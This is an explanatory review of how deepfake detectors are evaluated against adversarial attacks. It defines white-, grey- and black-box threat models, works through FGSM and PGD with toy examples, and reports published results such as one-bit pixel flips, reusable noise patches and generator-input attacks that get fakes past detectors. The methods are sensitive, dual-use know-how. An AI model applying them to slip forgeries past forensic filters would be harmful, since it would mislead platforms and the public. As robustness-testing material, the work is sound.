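# Evaluating the adversarial robustness of deepfake detectors under white-box, grey-box and black-box threat models

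## What is a deepfake detector, and what does it mean to attack one?

A deepfake detector is a classifier, usually a neural network, that gives an image or video frame a score for being fake and uses the score to label it real or fake. The word "deepfake" first meant video in which software had replaced one person's face with another's, but it now also covers images that a generative model made from scratch. Attacking a detector means altering a fake, usually too slightly for anyone to notice, so that the detector labels it real.

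Three groups published work on attacking deepfake detectors in 2020. Gandhi and Jain (2020) worked on still images of celebrity faces in *Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors*. Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked detectors of wholly synthetic images in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, and Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020) attacked detectors of manipulated video in *Adversarial Deepfakes*.

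### Faces and whole images

One kind of detector looks for manipulated faces. The review *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) sorts facial fakes into whole-face synthesis, identity swap, attribute manipulation (such as changing someone's apparent age) and expression swap. In a swap or an edit, most of the frame is still genuine footage, and blending the altered region into it leaves local traces. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) lists odd textures, artifacts along the blending boundary and physiological inconsistencies. Some early detectors looked for missing eye blinks, but a forger can remove this cue by adding pictures of closed eyes to the generator's training data.

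The other kind looks for wholly generated images. These have no seam, because every pixel came from the generator, so the detector relies on statistical traces spread over the whole picture. Upsampling is a common source of these traces, because many generators enlarge a small internal image, which leaves regular relations between neighbouring pixels. An entirely synthesised face has more in common with this group than with a face swap.

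*Can We Build a Monolithic Model for Fake Image Detection?* (2026) describes one model trained on both deepfakes and generated images. Its attention maps concentrate on the face for deepfakes and spread across the image for generated pictures. Specialised detectors do badly on fakes they were not built for. *On the Holistic Approach for Detecting Human Image Forgery* (2026) reports that a face detector could not handle synthetic full-body images, and that a detector built for generated images lacked the local analysis needed for subtle face edits. The two lines of work are now merging, because the newest image generators both edit photographs and make new ones. The Ant Group team trained its model on 12.5 million samples covering faces, documents, natural photographs and generated images.

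### One image through the pipeline

In the pipeline that Hussain and colleagues attacked, a face tracker finds the face in a video frame, software crops the frame to the face and resizes the crop to the network's input size, and the network labels it real or fake. *FaceForensics++* (2019), the source of a widely used set of manipulated face videos, enlarged the crop by a factor of 1.3 to include the whole face, and found that using this crop worked better than using the entire frame. Changes outside the crop never reach the network, so Hussain and colleagues altered only the face and put it back in the frame.

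Detectors of generated images usually skip the face crop. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) describes a commercial system whose image model takes the full frame at 384 × 384 pixels, passes it through four networks and averages their outputs. The system's separate model for video of people does crop the face, again with a 1.3 margin. Images can be cropped or resized to fit the input size. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (Pellegrini, Pandolfini et al., 2025) explains that cropping favours fine local traces, while resizing keeps the global context.

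The network receives an image as a list of numbers $x$, one for each colour channel of each pixel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. The network typically outputs two numbers, called logits, one for "real" and one for "fake", which the softmax function converts into probabilities that add up to one. The probability for "fake" is the score $f(x)$. The label depends on a threshold $\tau$. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacked images, labels an image fake if $f(x) \geq \tau$ and real otherwise. For video, the detector scores frames or short clips and combines the scores. Miyachi and Uys sample about 16 frames and give more weight to the confident scores.

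### The threshold, and why rare fakes push it up

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of fakes that the detector flags as fake, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real images that it flags as fake. "Positive" means "fake" here, as it does in most of the literature, though in one passage Carlini and Farid describe a false positive as a fake classified as real.

Lowering the threshold raises both the TPR and the FPR. In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026), a lower threshold on one detector raised the TPR from 88.9% to 91.3% and the FPR from 1.5% to 4.1%. The AUC is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR across all possible thresholds. It did not change, because it depends only on how the detector ranks images. It also equals the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random real image. For example, if three fakes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three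 real images score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the fake scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An attacker would like to bring the AUC down to 0, where every fake scores below every real image.

Where to put the threshold depends on how common fakes are. If a fraction $\pi$ of all images is fake, the share of flagged images that really are fake is

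$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

Positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of a detector's flags that are correct. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, consider a case where 1% of images are fake and the detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. Out of 10,000 images, the detector catches 90 of the 100 fakes but also flags 99 of the 9,900 real images, so only 48% of its flags are correct. At an FPR of 5%, it flags 495 real images, and about 15% of its flags are correct. Carlini and Farid used a 5% rate in their experiments and called it high, given how rare synthetic images are. Using measured error rates and a prevalence of 1%, *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) puts the precision of one detector at 57%, and that of an ensemble with 9.4 times its FPR at 13%.

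Even a prevalence of 1% may be too high an assumption. Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, estimated that at least 0.021% to 0.044% of active Twitter profiles used a face made by a generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator. At 0.044%, the detector in the worked case would be right in fewer than 4 flags out of 100. The estimate is a lower bound for one platform and one type of generator, so it may not apply to other settings, but it shows why an operator who plans to act on flags wants a very low FPR.

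Setting a detector's threshold to keep false positives low makes it miss more fakes. On a set of deepfake videos that circulated in 2024, Miyachi and Uys's system had an AUC of 0.822, but at an FPR of 1% it caught only 24% of the fakes, even without an attack.

### Perturbations and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, to make the model get it wrong. If the original image is $x$ and the alteration, or perturbation, is $\delta$, the altered image is $x + \delta$. The two most common measures of the perturbation's size are the ℓ∞ norm and the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. For $\delta = (0.02, -0.02, 0.01)$, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.02 and the ℓ2 norm is 0.03.

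The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the size of the largest perturbation that a test allows. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows each value in an 8-bit image to change by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Budgets under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms are on different scales. For example, changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 12.

The budget is a rough proxy for whether a person would notice the change. Carlini and Farid point out that these norms need not match perception, and that a real forger need not respect them. Someone who needs a fake profile picture can upload different ones until one passes, which takes ten attempts on average against a detector with a TPR of 90%. A test still needs some limit, because otherwise an attacker could swap the fake for a genuine photograph and count that as a success.

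A change of one or two brightness steps can alter a detector's verdict because small changes to many input values add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the input values. Shifting every value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the sum reduces the output by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of values. The effect grows with $n$, while the ℓ∞ norm of the change stays at $\varepsilon$. For example, if $m$ is 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is one brightness step, 1/255, the output for a 224 × 224 colour image drops by about 5.9. A logit of 3, meaning 95% fake, would fall to −2.9, meaning 5% fake. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing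 to happen.

### From one gradient step to many

The attacker uses the gradient to decide which way to push each input value. The gradient is a list with one entry per value, and each entry measures how fast some quantity, normally the loss $L(x, y)$, changes as that value increases. The loss is large when the detector gives a low score to the true label $y$. An attacker with full access to the network can compute the gradient exactly. Others have to estimate it or use the gradient of another model.

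The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

The step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget. If the loss were linear near $x$, no other perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget would raise it more. Some papers, such as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), put a minus sign in the formula because they step down the loss for the label the attacker wants instead of up the loss for the true label. With only two labels and the usual cross-entropy loss, the direction is the same.

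Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

$S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection just clips each value to its permitted range.

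This example shows one PGD step against an invented detector that takes three grey pixels, measured in brightness levels from 0 to 255. The detector's logit is $z = 0.10x_1 - 0.20x_2 + 0.05x_3 + 5.85$ and its score is $f = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The image is a fake, the budget is 8 and the step size is 4. The attack starts at a random point within the budget, as PGD commonly does.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
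|---|---|---|---|
| Original fake | 120 | 80 | 3 |
| Random start | 114 | 83 | 2 |
| Gradient of the loss at the start | −0.032 | +0.064 | −0.016 |
| After a step of 4 along the sign | 110 | 87 | −2 |
| Permitted range | 112 to 128 | 72 to 88 | 0 to 11 |
| After projection | 112 | 87 | 0 |

Pixel 1 exceeded the budget, so the projection returns it to 112. Pixel 3 went below 0, the value for black, so it is set back to 0. The score was 0.88 for the original and 0.68 at the random start. It is now 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5, so the label has flipped to real. Another step would reach (112, 88, 0), the same point FGSM reaches in one step, because this detector's logit is linear and the gradient signs never change. In a deep network the signs do change between steps, so the extra steps help.

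The threshold also affects how hard the attack is. If the operator had set it at 0.7 to flag fewer real images, the random start alone would have evaded the detector. When fakes are rare, the operator needs a high threshold to limit false alarms, so a forger doesn't have to lower the score as much.

PGD has become the standard test, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it arguably the most widely used attack of its type. This is partly because of an experiment by Mądry and colleagues, who ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. They tested two sets of tiny images and did not rule out rare, much more damaging perturbations that PGD misses.

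### Deliberate attack, accidental damage and the two errors

Images also change as they spread online, without anyone intending harm. Platforms recompress and resize them, and users crop them. Such changes can make a detector fail. Jia and colleagues report that established frequency-based and reconstruction-based methods correctly label between 0.1% and 46.3% of fakes that have been re-digitised, meaning captured again through a new channel. A forger can also make such changes deliberately to evade detection, which Carlini and Farid call laundering.

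Even so, recompression is the same operation whichever detector comes afterwards, while a PGD perturbation is computed from the gradient of a particular network. In the linear example, moving each of the 150,528 values up or down by one brightness step at random typically changes the output by about 0.015, because the changes mostly cancel. When the gradient determines the directions, the output changes by 5.9. Compression is not random noise, and it does its damage by removing the traces themselves, but it does not search for the worst case either, so resistance to compression is poor evidence of resistance to attack. The detector that Carlini and Farid chose as their main target had been trained on blurred and recompressed images and handled both well.

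An attack can also try to make a fake pass as real or a real image pass as fake. Gandhi and Jain perturbed only fakes, reasoning that an adversary wants fakes to pass as real "and not vice versa". Fraudsters and operators of false accounts benefit from that error. Carlini and Farid cite a fictional congressional candidate, invented by a 17-year-old student. Twitter verified the candidate's account, which used a synthetic portrait.

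Some attackers want the reverse error, in which a detector calls genuine media fake. This would help a politician embarrassed by a real recording, or anyone who wants a rival's photograph taken down. The attack is harder in one respect, because the detector has to check the altered copy rather than the original. Carlini and Farid tested it alongside the usual attack, and Eddoubi and colleagues perturbed both classes, using 19,200 generated and 4,800 real images at each perturbation budget. The attack can do harm even if it rarely succeeds. In a set of 10,000 images with 100 fakes, an attacker who gets an additional 1% of the real images flagged doubles the false alarms, and the share of flags that are correct falls from 48% to 31%.

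## What does the attacker know in a white-box, grey-box or black-box test?

In the worked PGD example, the attacker could read the detector's formula. A forger trying to get a fake past a social network's filter usually can't, so researchers have to state how much of the detector the attacker in a robustness test can see. They use three labels. A white-box attacker knows everything about the detector, including its weights, its preprocessing and any defence. A black-box attacker has no access to the internals and can at most submit images and see the detector's outputs. A grey-box attacker knows only some parts. These labels are coarse and papers apply them differently, so it is easier to start with the separate things an attacker may know.

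### The separate items of knowledge

The architecture is the layout of the network, and the weights are the numbers learned in training. To compute the gradient exactly, an attacker needs both. The architecture is usually easier to get because, as Gandhi and Jain note, deepfake detectors often reuse existing architectures that anyone can look up.

An attacker who has the training data can train a surrogate on it, and the surrogate will probably learn to detect many of the same traces as the target. Its weights will still differ from the target's, even if the architecture is the same, because training normally starts from random weights and uses the images in random order.

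Preprocessing is whatever the system does to an image before passing it to the network, such as cropping, resizing or recompressing. Miyachi and Uys's system, for example, uses one model for the full frame and another for a face crop. An attacker who doesn't know which of the two will handle a file doesn't know which pixels will affect the result.

Carlini and Farid point out that an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation needs a hard threshold, because it has to know when the label flips. PGD instead lowers the score as far as the budget allows, which is 0.37 in the three-pixel example. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold would lower the score to 0.37 and hope that the operator set the threshold above that.

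An attacker may know that a defence exists without knowing how it works. For example, a forger may have heard that a platform uses purification (processing each image to remove perturbations) but not know which method it uses.

Some defences use random numbers, for example to add noise before classification. If the operator fixed the random seed in advance, the seed is another secret that could leak. If the system draws new random numbers for every image, even a white-box attacker can't know them beforehand, only how the system draws them. Attackers usually respond with expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages the gradient over many random draws, as Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *VideoPure*, a purification method for video classifiers.

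Finally, the attacker may be able to submit images and see scores, only labels, or nothing. Scores are much more informative than labels. In the three-pixel example, the random start lowered the score without changing the label, so only an attacker who saw scores would know that it had helped.

The table shows what each label usually grants. "Varies" marks the items on which papers disagree.

| Item | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
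|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes | Usually | No, though often easy to guess |
| Weights | Yes | Varies | No |
| Training data | Yes | Sometimes, or similar data | Only the general kind |
| Preprocessing | Yes | Often | No |
| Threshold | Yes | Seldom stated | No |
| Presence of a defence | Yes | Varies | Varies |
| Design of a defence | Yes | Varies | No |
| Random seeds | Fixed seeds, but not fresh draws | No | No |
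| Scores or labels | Both | Sometimes | Scores, labels or neither |

### Two general schemes

The most explicit scheme comes from Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of research on attacks against machine learning. They write the attacker's knowledge as a list of four components,

$$\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of features the system uses, $f$ is the learning algorithm together with the loss it minimises, and $w$ is the trained parameters. A hat over a symbol means that the attacker has only a substitute for that component. They then distinguish these attackers:

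| Attacker | Knowledge |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge, white-box | $(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$ |
| Limited knowledge with surrogate data, grey-box | $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, f, \hat{w})$ |
| Limited knowledge with surrogate learners, grey-box | $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$ |
| Zero knowledge, black-box | $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \hat{\mathcal{X}}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$ |

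In the surrogate-data case, the attacker knows what kind of model the target is, collects data from a similar source and trains a copy. In the surrogate-learner case, the attacker doesn't know the kind of model either, or knows it but finds it too hard to attack directly, and trains a different kind of model.

Biggio and Roli argue that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows what the system is for, and therefore roughly what its developers trained it on. Anyone attacking a deepfake detector can assume that it learned from real and manipulated faces, and some of the standard datasets are public. The attacker also knows that the input is pixels. For an image detector, the zero-knowledge attacker therefore differs little from the limited-knowledge attacker with a surrogate learner, and mostly in knowledge of the preprocessing.

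*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has looser definitions but covers defences. Its white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings that the developer chooses before training). This includes adaptive attacks, which use knowledge of the defence. The black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system, and may be able to query the model. Grey-box covers everything in between. For example, an attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, know the parameters but not the training data, or hold data with the same distribution as the training data.

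Grey-box attackers can differ widely in strength. One who has the architecture and weights but not the training data can run a PGD attack as strong as a white-box attacker's, because computing the gradient doesn't require the training data. One who has the architecture but not the weights has to train a surrogate and hope that the attack transfers. Neither scheme lists the threshold as a separate item. This is a gap for detectors, because operators set the threshold separately and may change it without retraining anything.

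### The DUMB cases

Attackers who use a surrogate can differ in how closely it resembles the target. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) ran into this in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* when they tried to test large technology companies' models through their public interfaces. They had to train a surrogate without knowing the companies' training data, its class proportions or the model architecture. Their scheme compares the surrogate and target on **D**ataset so**u**rce, **M**odel architecture and **B**alance (the share of each class in the training data). Each can match or not, which gives eight cases, C1 to C8.

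Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) applied the scheme to deepfake detection in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*. They kept the classes balanced on both sides, which leaves four cases. The situations in the last column come from Alecci and colleagues.

| Case | Dataset | Architecture | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same | Same | Details leaked, or both sides use the best-known public choices |
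| C3 | Same | Different | Several comparable models exist, or the defender needed a smaller one |
| C5 | Different | Same | Each side gathered its own data but chose the same popular network |
| C7 | Different | Different | The sides share only the task |

An attacker outside the company can't tell which row applies. Alecci and colleagues write that only the white-box attacker knows the case in advance. The scheme is therefore more useful to a tester, who controls both sides and can run all four cases, than to anyone trying to describe a real forger.

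Alecci and colleagues treat C1 "for simplicity" as the white-box setting, in which the attacker can use the victim's own gradients. But in one of their two routes to C1, the attacker and victim happen to choose the same public dataset and architecture, and two networks trained that way would have different weights. Biggio and Roli would call that attacker grey-box. A paper that reports a C1 result should state whether the attacker used the target's actual weights or those of a separately trained network.

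The two papers also use the word "dataset" differently. For Alecci and colleagues it means the data on which each side trained its model. Serrano and colleagues trained both the surrogates and the detectors under attack on FaceForensics++, and for C5 and C7 they took the images to be attacked from Celeb-DF-V2. So the attacker and the defender share their training data in all four cases, but in C5 and C7 the test images are unfamiliar to both. Even without an attack, the detectors did worse on Celeb-DF-V2, with an average AUC of 79.8%, compared with 95.4% on FaceForensics++. Since the attack success rate in this study is the share of attacked images that the detector gets wrong, some of the successes in C5 and C7 may be mistakes that it would have made without the attack.

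### One label, several attackers

Carlini and Farid call their fifth attack black-box. The attacker can't see the detector's weights or query it, but knows that a detector is in place and what type it is. To simulate this attacker, they trained a surrogate detector on fakes from ProGAN, the image generator that also produced the target's training fakes. The surrogate was an 18-layer ResNet, and the target was a 50-layer ResNet. In Biggio and Roli's scheme, this is limited knowledge with a surrogate learner, which makes it grey-box. NIST's black-box attacker can query the model freely, so Carlini and Farid's attacker knows more about the detector but has less access to it. Jiang and colleagues reserve "black-box" for attackers who get no output and call those who can query "soft black-box".

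"Grey-box" is the least settled of the three. Some papers use it for partial knowledge of the model:

- Biggio and Roli's typical grey-box attacker knows the architecture and lacks the training data. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, it is the other way round: the attacker has the training data and doesn't know the architecture.
- *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019), which tests a defence built on JPEG compression, has more than one grey-box level. At the "moderate" one, the attacker knows the architecture and the settings of the defence, but not the weights or the training procedure.
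- In *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026), a study of attacks on hidden marks in generated images, the grey-box attacker holds a close relative of the verifier's encoder, such as the version from before fine-tuning. The paper states query access separately, and by default there is none.

Work on purification uses "grey-box" differently, usually for an attacker who has the full classifier, including its weights, but not the defence in front of it. Jiang and colleagues use the term this way, and so does *Purify++* (2023), though it adds that the attack could equally be called a transfer attack, with the bare classifier as the surrogate and the defended system as the target. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) takes that second view, classing the same attacker as transfer-based black-box and ranking it as the weakest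 in its list. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), which attacks defences that compress and rebuild the image, also uses "black-box", even though its attacker can use the classifier's gradients. Its grey-box attacker knows about the defence and can run images through it, but can't compute gradients through it. In *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training* (2018), the grey-box attacker knows the parameters, the architecture and the defence, which is close to what other papers call white-box.

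Suppose a paper reports that a detector with a purifier keeps 80% accuracy under grey-box attack. In Biggio and Roli's sense of "grey-box", the attacker knew the design but had to guess the weights. In the sense used in work on purification, the attacker didn't know that the image would pass through a purifier, so the 80% is weak evidence of how the detector will perform once forgers find out. Readers can't tell which attack was tested unless the paper lists what the attacker knew.

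Le, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), apply all three labels to deepfake detectors in yet another sense, to describe how much is known about the way the fakes were made. In the white-box setting, they made the fakes themselves with seven chosen tools, so they knew the source video, the target video and the method. In the grey-box setting, they used public collections about which they had partial information, and in the black-box setting they knew neither the sources nor the method. None of these tests involves computing a perturbation, so a good white-box score in the survey is not evidence that a detector resists PGD. Le and colleagues also rate white-box as the easiest setting for the detector, whereas white-box adversarial attacks are the hardest to withstand.

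### Why test white-box if attackers rarely have the weights?

Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and Farid apply the same idea to forensic classifiers. They write that a defence is only interesting if it works against an attacker who knows it is there, and that "security through obscurity" doesn't qualify.

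It isn't obvious what the key of a detector would be. One candidate is the set of secret test patterns in *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Neural Fingerprinting* (2018), whose defence checks how the network responds to them. The paper cites Kerckhoffs when it considers an attacker who has the classifier but not the patterns, and it also considers an attacker who obtains the patterns. The weights would make a poor key because a good key is easy to replace after a leak, and replacing weights means retraining the detector. They also protect less than a key does, since transfer attacks work without them.

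Other parts of the detector are even harder to keep secret. *AESOP* (2026), a study of attacks that overload AI pipelines, notes that production systems tend to use well-known architectures, which attackers can often identify from response times, documentation or deliberate fingerprinting of the model. Some detectors are already public. Le and colleagues selected 16 for their tests, requiring that each have public code and pretrained weights. If a platform installs one of these unchanged, a forger who guesses which one can download it and gain white-box access.

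Another reason for white-box tests is that an attacker can always ignore extra knowledge, so the best white-box attack does at least as well as the best attack with less information at the same budget. Biggio and Roli describe the result as an upper bound on the damage. A detector that survives the strongest white-box attack within 4/255 will also survive every transfer and query attack within 4/255. In practice, testers can't be sure they have run the strongest attack. If a transfer attack beats the white-box one, the white-box test has gone wrong, often because of gradient masking. But white-box results don't depend on the tester's choice of surrogate, whereas a detector may pass a transfer test only because the surrogates were a bad match.

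The usual objection to white-box tests is that deployed detectors don't expose their weights. Eddoubi and colleagues say that these detectors are typically proprietary or reachable only through an interface, and Serrano and colleagues call white-box attacks "largely unrealistic" for that reason. Serrano and colleagues also doubt that query attacks are realistic, because they need so many submissions, and Jiang and colleagues think that repeated access is getting harder to obtain. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* mentions technical ways to keep weights confidential, such as serving the model only through a cloud interface.

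Real attackers may not try to use gradients. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers looked through 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation.

The reply is a good one for predicting how many fakes will get through next month. A white-box success rate of 99% is close to useless for that, and a test with plausible surrogates and ordinary image editing is more informative. The reply is a much weaker reason for calling a detector robust. A detector that fails a white-box test but passes a transfer test depends on the secrecy of its weights, which may be acceptable for a while, but the operator ought to know it. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, and says that the main reason to study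 white-box attacks is to test systems against the worst case and to evaluate defences. Evaluators who have the resources for both tests should run both and report the results separately.

### Who moves first

What an attacker can know also depends on timing. A forger who studies a detector after a platform deploys it can, in principle, learn any of the items in the table. But a forger who posted a fake before the detector existed can't have known its weights, even if they are public today.

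Carlini and Farid discuss both the case where the defender goes first and the case where the forger does. When the defender goes first, the forger has the advantage, because the forger needs only one successful attack and the defender has to stop all of them. The forger goes first when, for example, a fact-checking organisation runs a new detector over old news photographs. The defender then probably knows what tools the forger could have used, which favours the defender over months or years. This may not help much on social media, where a post gets most of its attention within hours and a correct verdict a year later comes too late to prevent the harm.

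Biggio and Roli describe a reactive arms race in spam filtering, in which each side learned only from the other's last move. In 2005, spammers began putting their text inside images, where text filters couldn't read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures, and spammers then added noise patterns to confuse the software. Biggio and Roli recommend that designers instead simulate likely attacks before deployment and fix what they find, and a robustness evaluation is that kind of simulation.

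Tests also differ in whether the attacker or the detector moves first. In the usual white-box test, the evaluator freezes the detector and then computes the attack, so the attacker moves second. With a fixed set of attacked images, such as RAID, the attacker moves first, because Eddoubi and colleagues made the images without reference to any detector that someone might later test on them. The set is easy to reuse, but it doesn't show how a new detector would perform against a forger who adapts to it.

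### Writing the assumptions down

A short statement of what the attacker knows can settle most of these ambiguities. Eddoubi and colleagues list, for each experiment, whether the attacker has access to the target and which surrogates produced the attack. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) give more detail in *Ghosts Beneath Textures*, which proposes a detector of generated images. Their attacker wants a generated image to pass as real without visibly changing it. The attacker has no access to the target's parameters, gradients, training data or outputs, but may know common detector designs and train surrogates. Wang, Qin and colleagues leave the target out of the surrogate set and limit their claims to the attacks they ran, so the claims don't cover white-box attacks or attacks optimised against their detector. But they write in the introduction that the detector resists "adaptive evasion attacks",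 a term that usually refers to the kind of attack their threat model rules out. Readers can notice this inconsistency because the paper states its threat model. The statement would be better if it also mentioned the threshold and the preprocessing.

Here is what such a statement could look like for a grey-box test of an invented face detector:

The attacker alters fake face images so that the detector labels them real, and changes no pixel value in the submitted PNG file by more than 4/255. The attacker knows the detector's architecture (ResNet-50), its public training dataset, how faces are cropped and resized, and that the operator uses no purification or other defence. The attacker does not know the trained weights, the random seed of the training run, or the threshold, which the operator set for a false positive rate of 1%. The attacker also cannot submit images to the detector or see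 its scores or labels. The attack uses three surrogate detectors, none of them the target, that the evaluators trained on the same dataset. One is a ResNet-50 with a different seed. The evaluators froze the target detector before they computed any attack. The results do not cover attackers who hold the weights or can query the detector.

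## How is a white-box test run, and what has it shown?

Some white-box attacks search for the smallest change that moves a fake's score across the detector's decision threshold. Others, including PGD, limit the size of the change and search for the most damaging one within that limit.

### The smallest change and the worst change

A minimum-distortion attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) < \tau.$$

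Gradient descent copes badly with a condition like this, so Carlini and Farid moved it into the quantity they minimise:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 + c\,f(x+\delta).$$

The constant $c$ sets the trade-off between the two terms. If it is too small, the detector still labels the image fake, and if it is too large, the score falls far below the threshold and the perturbation is bigger than necessary. The best value differs from image to image, so Carlini and Farid find it by binary search. They start with limits of 0 and 100 and try the midpoint, which becomes the new upper limit if the attack succeeds and the new lower limit if it fails. Each trial takes 1,000 steps of gradient descent, and ten trials narrow $c$ to an interval of about 0.1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the source of this method, reports that the smallest successful $c$ gave a perturbation within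 5% of the best available one 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time.

A fixed-budget attack has no $c$ to tune:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} f(x+\delta).$$

The invented three-pixel detector shows how the two differ. The table gives the lowest score an attacker can reach at several ℓ∞ budgets.

| Largest change to any pixel, in brightness steps | Lowest reachable score |
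|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.37 |

The answer to the minimum-distortion problem is 7 steps with the threshold at 0.5 and 4 steps with the threshold at 0.7. The answer to the fixed-budget problem at 8 steps is 0.37 at both thresholds.

A minimum-distortion attack measures how much a forger has to change a given picture, and a fixed-budget attack measures how many fakes get through if forgers stay within a limit. A result at one budget doesn't show whether a smaller change would also have worked. A detector that fails at 8/255 might also fail at 1/255, or it might hold out until 7/255. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for this kind of test, recommends reporting the mean or median distance for minimum-distortion attacks, because their success rate should always be 100%. It also recommends plotting accuracy against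 the budget, which provides both measurements.

### Carlini and Farid's attacks

Carlini and Farid's main target was the ResNet-50 that Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues had trained for a 2020 paper on 720,000 images, half of them real and half ProGAN fakes. It had an AUC of 0.97 on the 94,036 images that Wang's group released. Carlini and Farid drew 10,000 fakes from that set, each 224 × 224 pixels, and set the detector's threshold for a false positive rate of 5%.

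The minimum-distortion attack needed an ℓ2 change of only 0.02 to reduce the true positive rate to 50%, and 0.1 to reduce it to 0.1%. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image, 0.02 is about a hundredth of a brightness step per value. An ordinary image file can't store a change that small, so saving the picture as an 8-bit PNG rounded the perturbation away and the attack stopped working.

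Carlini and Farid limited every change to one brightness step, which amounts to flipping the lowest bit of a value, and tried to alter as few pixels as possible. After each round they restored the pixels that had changed least, barred them from changing again, and reran the attack on the rest. Flipping the lowest bit in 1% of the pixels got half the fakes past the detector. Changing 2% of the pixels got 71.3% through, changing 4% got 89.7% through, and nearly all got through with fewer than 11% changed. These images still fooled the detector after they were saved as PNG or even JPEG files.

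Minimum-distortion attacks can leave the AUC almost unchanged even if every fake passes as real. They stop when a fake's score is just under the threshold, and at a false positive rate of 5%, such a fake still scores higher than 95% of real images, so the AUC could stay near 0.95. The fixed-budget attack keeps lowering the score. When allowed to change the lowest bit of every pixel, it cut the AUC to 0.0005, an almost perfectly inverted ranking.

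Both attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. Carlini and Farid also tried two attacks that a forger computes once and reuses. The first was a visible 24 × 24 pixel patch of noise, covering about 1% of the picture, which they optimised on 5,000 other images and then pasted into the corner of every fake. It reduced the AUC to 0.08. The second changed the input to StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces that takes one vector for high-level attributes such as pose and another for low-level ones such as freckles. They searched for a single low-level vector that would make the detector classify the output as real whatever the high-level vector was, and the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.17. No perturbation budget applies to this attack because it produces different, equally realistic faces, with no original picture to compare them with.

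Making real images look fake was harder. The attack had to alter just under 7% of the pixels to flip half of the real images, compared with 1% to flip half of the fakes. Carlini and Farid found this somewhat surprising.

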